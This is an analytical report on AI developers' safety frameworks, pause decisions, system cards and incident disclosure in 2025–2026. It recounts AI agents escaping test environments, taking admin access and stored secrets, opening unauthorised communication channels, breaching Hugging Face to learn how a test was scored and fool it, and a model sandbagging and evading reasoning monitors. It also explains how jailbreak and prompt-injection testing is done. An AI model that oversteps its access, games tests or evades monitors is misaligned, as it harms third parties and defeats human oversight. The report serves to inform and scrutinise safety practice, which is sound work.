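The conditions are weaker than they look, however. If the competitor has no safeguards, almost any safeguards are more protective. The condition about overall risk is also easy to meet in the situation the clause was written for, because one more source of help adds little risk when another is freely available. A third developer could then make the same argument by pointing to two weakly protected models, and a fourth by pointing to three. If the first developer later strengthened its safeguards, the other models would still be weakly protected. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening, since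 several companies measure risk relative to competitors. Google DeepMind made an even broader reservation in its February 2025 framework, which said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The best safeguard in OpenAI's clause is the public acknowledgement, since outsiders would at least know that the company had used the clause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since argued against the principle behind it, saying at a 2026 conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

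The 2025 revision loosened OpenAI's framework in some ways but also added to it. The Decoder noted that OpenAI added reports on how well its safeguards work to its existing reports on capabilities. The ailabwatch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearly better organised and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI had not said how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

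OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter, or handle it through its usage rules. Five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. A persuasive model could therefore trigger a formal review at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

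### Anthropic gives up its duty to pause

In its first framework, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its protections fell behind its models. By early 2026 it was finding its thresholds hard to apply. On February 10 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

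Under the new version, Anthropic no longer has to stop unilaterally when its protections fall short. Instead, it promised to publish roadmaps with detailed safety goals and risk reports that quantify the combined risk from all its deployed models. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Another revision that month clarified that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which adds no obligation because any company is free to do so.

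The exchange benefits outsiders because a risk report gives them evidence and reasoning they can criticise, whereas under the old policy they mostly learned which side of a threshold a model was on. But the new policy doesn't require Anthropic to act when a report contains bad news. The old duty to pause was valuable because Anthropic accepted it before knowing how much money a pause would cost.

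Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, companies with weaker protections would soon have the most capable models. The careful developer would lose its influence and the frontier models it needs for safety research. The least careful companies would then set the pace of development, and the world could end up more dangerous than if nobody had stopped.

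Axios reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined frameworks across the industry. Their criticism has force, although it is unsurprising from a panel that includes several people who have long campaigned about catastrophic risk. Anthropic already had competitors when it made its promise to pause in 2023. If competition is a good reason not to pause now, it was then too, and the company should have said that its promise depended on what others did.

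Anthropic's argument is strongest for misuse. A criminal who can't get help from one model may be able to use another, so a lone pause may prevent few attacks. The argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own model. If a model in training is likely to break out of its test environment and attack another company's computers, stopping the training prevents that attack, even if competitors cause similar accidents. A framework could make pauses over misuse risks depend on what competitors do, but require pauses over loss-of-control risks regardless.

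The argument also barely covers the length of a pause. A company may well lose its place at the frontier if it stops for a year, but probably not if it stops for two weeks.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI responded by temporarily suspending research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

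Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing a new model, Astra. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. On August 18, it said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

The evidence about Astra soon became clearer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the company's previous model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a hardened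 operating system. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

By then OpenAI had restarted the large training run, on August 28, three weeks after it first said it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It had isolated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring, which now used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release.

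The threshold did have an effect, because OpenAI recognised a dangerous ability it had described in advance and accepted delays and costs as a result. But the company had never specified which protections would be enough at the Critical level. It worked them out during a product launch and judged for itself that they were sufficient. The measures may well be good. In one test based on the July incident, the previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Still, a company that sets its standard after seeing the model is under strong pressure to choose one it can meet.

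The July incident also revealed a weakness in capability thresholds, which are of limited use if a model can do serious damage before reaching them. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face were below the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training run in which models used tools.

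Anthropic, OpenAI's biggest competitor, did not join the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. But by then Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its guardrails may have improved after those breaches, but the claim needed more support than the company's own statement.

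Anthropic had argued that if one developer stopped, its competitors would carry on. Anthropic did carry on when OpenAI stopped for a few weeks in August. But OpenAI still released Astra that autumn and remained at the frontier, so the consequences Anthropic had predicted didn't follow. This is evidence that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without falling behind, but not that it could stop for long.

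OpenAI paused training again in September, after discovering that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It told the Associated Press that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). One of the companies criticised in July for weakening its written commitments had therefore stopped training twice in three months. Frameworks are evidently a poor guide to what a company will do, whether that is more or less than it committed to. Both pauses were also OpenAI's own choice, and managers with different priorities could choose differently.

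The rewritten Preparedness Framework does not seem to have appeared by early December. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI added that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9, and the company described its protections in a November 18 overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The April 2025 version, including the clause about competitors, therefore still appears to be in force. OpenAI (2026) also calls it the foundation of its approach in announcing a separate framework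 for legal compliance.

### Can developers agree on a common limit?

If a developer that pauses alone would fall behind its competitors, the obvious remedy is for all developers to stop at the same point. Support for this grew inside the companies during 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Pachocki wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

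On November 22 Pachocki proposed defining the stopping point by shared limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they understood their models better and had better monitoring tools. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. He did not say where the first limit should be.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability p that it gave to each piece that actually came next. Over N pieces,

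perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log p).

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI published a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its latest models score below 0.8. These figures are below 1, so they must be on another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one.

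The measure is attractive as a common yardstick because it gives a single number that a developer can calculate early in training, before anyone has turned the model into a product. In OpenAI's experience, each fall in the score has brought new abilities, first fluent conversation, later expert-level cybersecurity and most recently results on open mathematical problems. But scores are comparable only if developers use the same text and divide it up in the same way. The text would also have to stay secret, since a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well.

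On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, widened the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

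A limit on perplexity could, however, push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Perplexity mainly tracks the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning can then make the model much better at writing exploits or pursuing long tasks without improving its text prediction, so a developer that had reached the limit could go on increasing these abilities. The training that OpenAI stopped in August was reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity alone might not have affected it. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover reinforcement learning, but nobody has yet specified them.

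A limit would also have to bind more than two companies. If only OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a number, they could still face the same problem as a company that pauses alone, because xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers could carry on. Governments could extend the limit to everyone, but the US government showed little interest in the autumn. President Trump agreed with President Xi in September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

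## What do developers publish when they release a model?

Any shared limit on capability would depend on knowing how capable each new model is and how well its safeguards work. Outsiders learn this mainly from system cards, which are reports that developers publish about their own models.

These cards have no standard form. To judge a release, a reader needs to know which version of the model the developer tested, how hard the testers tried, what the model scored, whether its safeguards were on, who else checked, and why the developer considered the result good enough. Leaving out any of these makes the others less informative, because a low score, for instance, means little if the testers hardly tried.

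### Four recent releases

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it released the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The system card was out by November 11, when the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed and quoted it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

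Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists October 13 as the date of the Gemini 4 Argon card. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety the same day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's much longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is also from October. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is from April, so it describes an older generation of models than the other three documents do.

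| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Grok 4.20 |
| Date of card | By November 11, 2026, at most two days after release | September 3, 2026, release day | October 13, 2026 | April 7, 2026 |
| Dangers covered | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; influence campaigns; misaligned behaviour | Cyberattacks; biological and violent misuse; misaligned behaviour | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; loss of control | Harmful requests, with a focus on catastrophic risk; hijacking by hidden instructions |
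| How testers pushed the model | Teams used it in a long research exercise | Attacking models adapted to its answers | Separate accounts of elicitation for cyberattacks and manipulation | Single-message attacks from a fixed set |
| Example of a result | No biology report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions | "No significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research | Refused "almost all" harmful requests in chat |
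| Tests of safeguards | Yes | Yes, on the model without production filters | Yes, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm | Yes, on the model's refusals |
| Outside testers | METR; UK AI Security Institute | Gray Swan, on hidden instructions | Used for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Unnamed, with an early version of the model |
| Case for release | Below the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research; low misalignment risk | Critical for cyberattacks, but with stronger safeguards | A separate conclusion for each danger | No procedure linking thresholds to release, according to the Future of Life Institute |

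OpenAI kept changing Astra's card after the release and logged each change. On September 22 it corrected the scores on a medical test because it had set up the earlier runs wrongly. It also added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Earlier that month it had clarified which of its alignment tests it built after training, which matters because a model will naturally do well on a test that resembles its training. It had also added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Without the log, people who read the card on release day would have had no reason to reread it.

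### How hard did the testers try?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Testers should match what a likely attacker could do, which might include giving the model more computing time, giving it tools, or retraining it.

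The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. If a model solves a problem on one try in ten, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The institute's comparison includes biology tests that allow five attempts. Whether 10% or 41% is the better measure of danger depends on the attacker. A hacker can run all five attempts and see which one works, but a novice with five different laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which is correct.

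Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should test a model both before and after adding safety measures, and found that most reported only one of the two. Testing before shows what someone could get from the model after stealing it or talking it out of its refusals, while testing after shows what it gives users with the safeguards in place. In their case study, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o was highly capable at dangerous tasks and also complied with many harmful requests. The combination is more worrying than either finding alone, because a dangerous ability matters less if the model reliably refuses to use it, and compliance matters less if the answers are useless.

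OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, without the filters it uses in production. A real attacker would face those filters too, so the finished product should be harder to break than the scores suggest. The scores on the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* are for the model with its safeguards on unless marked otherwise. This is sensible for customers, who want to know what they are buying, but the scores are no basis for judging danger, because anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would in effect be using Mythos.

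A model may also deliberately underperform during a test. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to do this, the monitors that read its reasoning could miss it. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to evade the monitors, and in ordinary alignment tests Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But the finding weakens any argument that rests on a low score. OpenAI deserves credit for putting it in the overview of the card, even though it was unlikely to help sales. Google's report on Argon has a section on the same problem in its weapons tests.

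### What Anthropic's biology exercise measured

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for one. Ideally, it compares a group that has the model with a similar group that does not. Such trials are expensive, but they measure this help more directly than an exam does, because a model can answer questions about viruses well and still give poor guidance to someone in a laboratory.

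Anthropic ran an exercise with a similar purpose for Mythos 5.2. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and sixteen on one about rare earths. In the first group, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 in the second. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, was 8.4 working days.

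If the participants had 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that Mythos made them about seven and a half times faster. That estimate is based on the graders' judgment rather than the time taken by a group without the model, and the participants were also guessing about what they could have done without it. The work was not very good either. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of minor variations and cited literature with only a shallow connection to the problem.

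The exercise may also have understated the danger, because teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools that was not necessarily caused by the model. A determined group with its own engineers might fix such problems and get further.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not reached its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns whether a model could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and use such a weapon. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher score would have changed it. He has a point, because it is unclear whether even a 5 for feasibility would have been enough. If Anthropic doesn't set a figure beforehand, every model can be a little better than the last without any of them crossing the threshold.

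He disagrees with Anthropic about automated AI research. A few days before his review, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. If Anthropic still sets its threshold for automated AI research at a doubling of the speed of AI progress, METR's central estimate is just below the threshold and its upper figure is well above it. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it is below the threshold, but with so much uncertainty, that decision depends on how sure it wants to be.

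Google's finding of "no significant end-to-end acceleration" is compatible with METR's estimate, because the two concern different companies and perhaps different quantities. Google also found that AI was automating some parts of research while people remained involved. For example, engineers might write code three times as fast but still wait just as long for experiments to finish.

### Two jailbreak results that nobody can compare

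xAI and OpenAI both report on the danger that a user will talk the model into helping with a serious crime. According to xAI, Grok 4.20 refuses almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. OpenAI reports high refusal rates for Astra on a set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. A reader might conclude that the two models are about equally safe, but the results don't support this.

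xAI used its own collection of jailbreak templates, each consisting of a single message. OpenAI's prompts came from attacking models that it had instructed to defeat earlier versions of GPT. Half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to see whether the model could resist something unfamiliar. In another test the attackers read Astra's answers and changed their approach over several messages. To compare the models, one would have to run the same attacks on both, or at least know how often each set of attacks succeeds against some third model.

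The number of attempts is just as important. In its test with several messages, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it withstands every one of n attacks. Suppose that a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attacks. On single attacks it scores 99%. If the attacks are independent, its chance of withstanding 100 of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

Two developers could therefore report 99% and 37% for the same model. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the model's true chance of resisting them would probably be below 37%.

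The companies also count different things. xAI measures how often a jailbreak makes Grok answer requests that it would otherwise have refused. Two models can have the same rate on this measure even if one answers far more harmful requests. For example, if a model refuses all of 100 harmful requests in plain words and jailbreaks get it to answer five, the rate is 5%. If a second model refuses only 60 of the 100 and jailbreaks get it to answer three of those, the rate is also 5%, but it has answered 43 harmful requests in total. xAI also reports how often Grok refuses harmful requests without a jailbreak, so readers can correct for this if the two tests use the same requests.

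Finally, a model can answer an attacker without helping them. In its multi-message test, OpenAI scores a response that could meaningfully assist the attacker worse than a harmless one. A developer that counted every reply except a refusal as a successful attack would get a different figure, because it would also count replies that were nonsense.

Comparing developers' results would therefore require the requests or a shared sample of them, the strength of the attacks, the number of attempts, the starting refusal rate on the same requests, and the rule for scoring an answer. Developers could give the prompts to a trusted tester to run on every model, since publishing them in full would help attackers. Such testing can reveal differences between developers. When FAR.AI tested safeguards under identical conditions, OpenAI's held and xAI's did not.

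### Who else looked?

Outside testers can catch mistakes that a developer has missed or would rather not find. The Future of Life Institute distinguishes outsiders who review a company's own tests from those who run tests themselves before release. A reviewer may notice that the company stopped testing too early or drew too strong a conclusion, but only someone with access to the model can find a danger the company never tested for.

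The value of external testing depends on its terms. A tester who relies on the developer for fees, or for access to the next model, has a reason to soften criticism. Readers should know about this dependence, even though it doesn't make the findings false. The time allowed is just as important. Three days may be enough to run a prepared set of questions, but not to build tools that a model could use to attack a well-defended network. It also matters whether the tester could switch off the model's safeguards, and whether it could publish its findings without the developer's permission.

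Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on testing by METR and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, which develops automated tools for attacking AI systems, to test whether hidden instructions in a web page or file could take over Astra. Google's report has sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. xAI gives the least detail about its outside testing. It says evaluators tried to overcome the model's refusals on an early version, but doesn't name them or say how long they had access. Later training can change how a model behaves, so results from an early version may not apply to the one customers use.

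The Future of Life Institute compared the companies' testing more broadly, using evidence up to June 2026. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a wider range of tests and involved a variety of outsiders. Anthropic stood out for solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers, with strong elicitation of the models' abilities. The institute found "gaping holes" in xAI's tests, including a lack of data on automated AI research. It listed no recent progress for xAI or DeepSeek, and its panel gave DeepSeek an F for risk assessment. The evidence doesn't cover models released since June, so Meta and DeepSeek may have published more with their newer ones.

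Meta's strength was its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws and cover factors in catastrophic risk. Many companies pay for reports of ordinary software flaws, such as a way to read another customer's messages, but those payments don't reward anyone for finding a jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons. In the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI had disclosed enough about its bounty for AI flaws and Anthropic had not. This was one of only two indicators on which OpenAI earned a point and Anthropic did not.

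Most outsiders can try a model only once it is public, so bug bounties can't replace testing before release. After release, they help because thousands of people may look for flaws in ways that no test team would think of. But if a company keeps the reports secret, outsiders can't learn how many reports of serious flaws it paid for or how long it took to fix those flaws.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

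In the spring of 2025 several developers released models with a late or short safety report, or with none. The best-known case was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could use before Google had published a model card. On April 3 the head of product for Gemini said that the company had not published one because it considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

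Fortune (2025) asked Google whether the British or American safety institutes had tested its newer Gemini model, and Google's statement did not address the question. The company had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the magazine that Google had promised reports on its models, first to the Biden administration in 2023 and again under the G7's code of conduct in 2024.

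Google published a model card on April 16 that did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later it added that "third party external testers" had taken part, but did not name them. Readers could not tell whether the testers were a government institute with full access or a contractor who spent an afternoon on the work.

Releasing a model early to find problems can be a good idea, and a first version doesn't need a ninety-page report. But criminals can use any model that the public can use, even one labeled "experimental", so by the time of release a developer should have tested it for severe dangers and should be able to publish at least a short summary.

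Other companies also disclosed little that spring. Fortune reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's, which one expert had called "meager". OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. That is a fair reason if the new model is no more dangerous than older ones, but the developer makes that judgment itself, and nobody else can check it without a report.

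xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, describes versions that customers could already use.

Google also planned to publish only one full safety report for each model family. Bankston objected that a version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original model. A sensible compromise would be one full report for the family and a short supplement for each important variant, with new tests for the abilities that have changed. OpenAI did something like this when it added Sol and Luna to Astra's card.

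Google's practice has improved since then. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* assessed that model's severe risks separately and described the work on harmful manipulation as exploratory. The report on Argon is more than ninety pages long and includes sections on elicitation and outside testing, which the 2025 card should have had.

It is unclear whether later variants get their own cards. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a stronger Gemini 4 model on October 28, two weeks after Argon's card, and advertised its cybersecurity abilities. Yet Google DeepMind's chronological list of cards had no entry between Argon's on October 13 and another model's on November 5. Google may have added Carbon's card when the model became generally available on November 10 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Even if it did, anyone with earlier access had to rely on a report about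 a weaker model.

New laws have since made some of these documents compulsory for the largest developers, so the improvement may be partly due to legal pressure as well as criticism. But these don't fully explain it. For example, much of what OpenAI disclosed about Astra's ability to evade monitors goes beyond what critics of the short 2025 cards had asked for.

### Training data, computing power and use

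Even long system cards contain little about how developers built the model or what happened after people began to use it. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data and training compute, the computing power used to build a model. The companies disclosed similarly little about how people use their flagship models and how that use affects the economy.

In Astra's card, for example, OpenAI writes that it trained the model on diverse data and filtered it, partly to reduce personal information, and then describes in general terms how its models learn to reason. The Transparency Index calls for much more detail. Twelve of its 100 indicators concern how a company acquired its data, including the five largest sources for each method, and nine more cover computing power and its environmental impact. Anthropic doesn't seem to be moving toward this level of detail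 either, since Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training summary in its latest card and those in earlier ones.

Outsiders who knew the training data could check any claim that a developer had removed dangerous biology from it, and whether the model had already seen the answers to its tests. No company in the index adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and tests. OpenAI built a newer test for Astra when it suspected such overlap. Readers of other cards usually can't tell whether the developer took similar care.

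The computing power used to train a model gives a rough idea of how far it goes beyond the last one. If a developer used ten times as much as before, old test results are a poor guide to the new model, and the developer should test again from the beginning. AI21 Labs disclosed its figure in 2024, about 6 × 10²³ calculations, but not in 2025. Commercial secrecy is a likelier reason for the change than safety, since the figure would hardly help a criminal. It is also a more understandable reason at companies whose competitors would study the figure closely.

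The most serious omission may be information about how people use the model after release. Tests before release are meant to predict what people will do with a model and how often its safeguards will fail. Only the developer can check these predictions against millions of real conversations. If a developer reported that its model resisted 99% of attacks in tests, and users then broke its safeguards every day, the public might never find out that the tests had been a poor guide.

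## What do outsiders learn about models in internal use and about incidents?

Developers write system cards for the models they release, but they normally publish much less about models they keep internal, which may be more capable than anything they sell. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and outsiders might never have heard of it without the break-in.

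### Why models can be dangerous before release

Testing a model with some of its safeguards switched off shows its abilities more accurately but makes an accident more likely. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked computers that weren't part of its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These preliminary experiments suggest that a model can be far more dangerous during testing than when customers use it.

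Developers also run these tests a great many times. For Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. That is about one run in 23,500. If all the runs had been alike, someone who watched 1,000 of them would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the chance of no break-in would have been

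(1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96.

The risk depends heavily on the test. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A model used inside the company also starts close to valuable systems. In July, OpenAI's agents (copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks) gained administrator access to part of the company's own research infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its intrusion detection tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

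Once a model is public, customers and researchers can notice when it misbehaves and tell others. Before that, outsiders normally depend on the developer's staff to notice and on the developer to publish what they found.

### What developers say about monitoring internal use

The survey for the AI Safety Index had three questions about internal deployment, but four of the nine companies did not return it. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its safety framework to internal deployment, and Z.ai with some measures against the threats that internal deployment poses. Outsiders can't learn from such credits how much internal use a company monitors, or whether a monitor can stop a model in the middle of a task.

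OpenAI and Anthropic gave more specific accounts in August, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Before the break-ins, both companies had monitored models that helped engineers write code more closely than many tests in which a model was told to hack. OpenAI had monitored its models' written reasoning in many frontier training runs and in most of its engineers' use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored internal coding agents and some high-risk tests, but generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards.

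OpenAI and Anthropic have since widened their monitoring. OpenAI now requires it for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Anthropic has built a system that blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also asked outside organisations to monitor its unreleased models in real time when testing them with reduced cyber safeguards.

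OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to make them better at recognising such behaviour. Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents and reported in a follow-up on September 9 that its live blocking system reliably caught the behaviour, but that a monitor which reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the most worrying case.

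### Who knew what about the July incident?

Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents communicate without permission and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, but the test continues | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software service | OpenAI's incident responders |
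| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder; OpenAI doesn't know that its agents are responsible |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public knows of an attack by AI agents, but not whose they are |
| July 19 | OpenAI's own alert | OpenAI's security staff, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds the link and informs Hugging Face | Both companies |
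| July 21 | OpenAI admits its involvement | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports | The public |

OpenAI had warnings, but the team that saw the first signs in May, the staff who handled the June alert and the leaders who dealt with the July 5 incident had different information. According to OpenAI, those leaders did not know that the agents had set up a channel for exchanging messages, or how much it mattered. They had the damaged service repaired, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and let the hacking tests resume on July 7, four days before the breach of Hugging Face began.

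Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. OpenAI therefore learned partly from Hugging Face that its own models were responsible. Willison (2026) picks out this exchange as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

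OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident within about a day of making the connection. This was fast, and no law required it, mainly because California's law applies to much graver incidents. Eight weeks passed between the first signs and the admission, almost all of them before OpenAI understood what was happening.

It is harder to say how voluntarily OpenAI admitted its role. Hugging Face had already published its notice, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have kept this secret for long. But OpenAI had disclosed a different escape the day before, in which an unreleased model left its test environment and posted on the software site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

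The first announcement left many questions unanswered. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI staff presented a timeline at a security conference on August 5, and OpenAI published the full report 36 days after the admission.

### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examine the models' behaviour, on terms described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three spent six days at OpenAI, spoke in depth with nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

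OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the reviewers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The reviewers then significantly expanded and revised their report. They would have understood much less from the first selection alone.

According to early accounts, the models attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. METR found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program.

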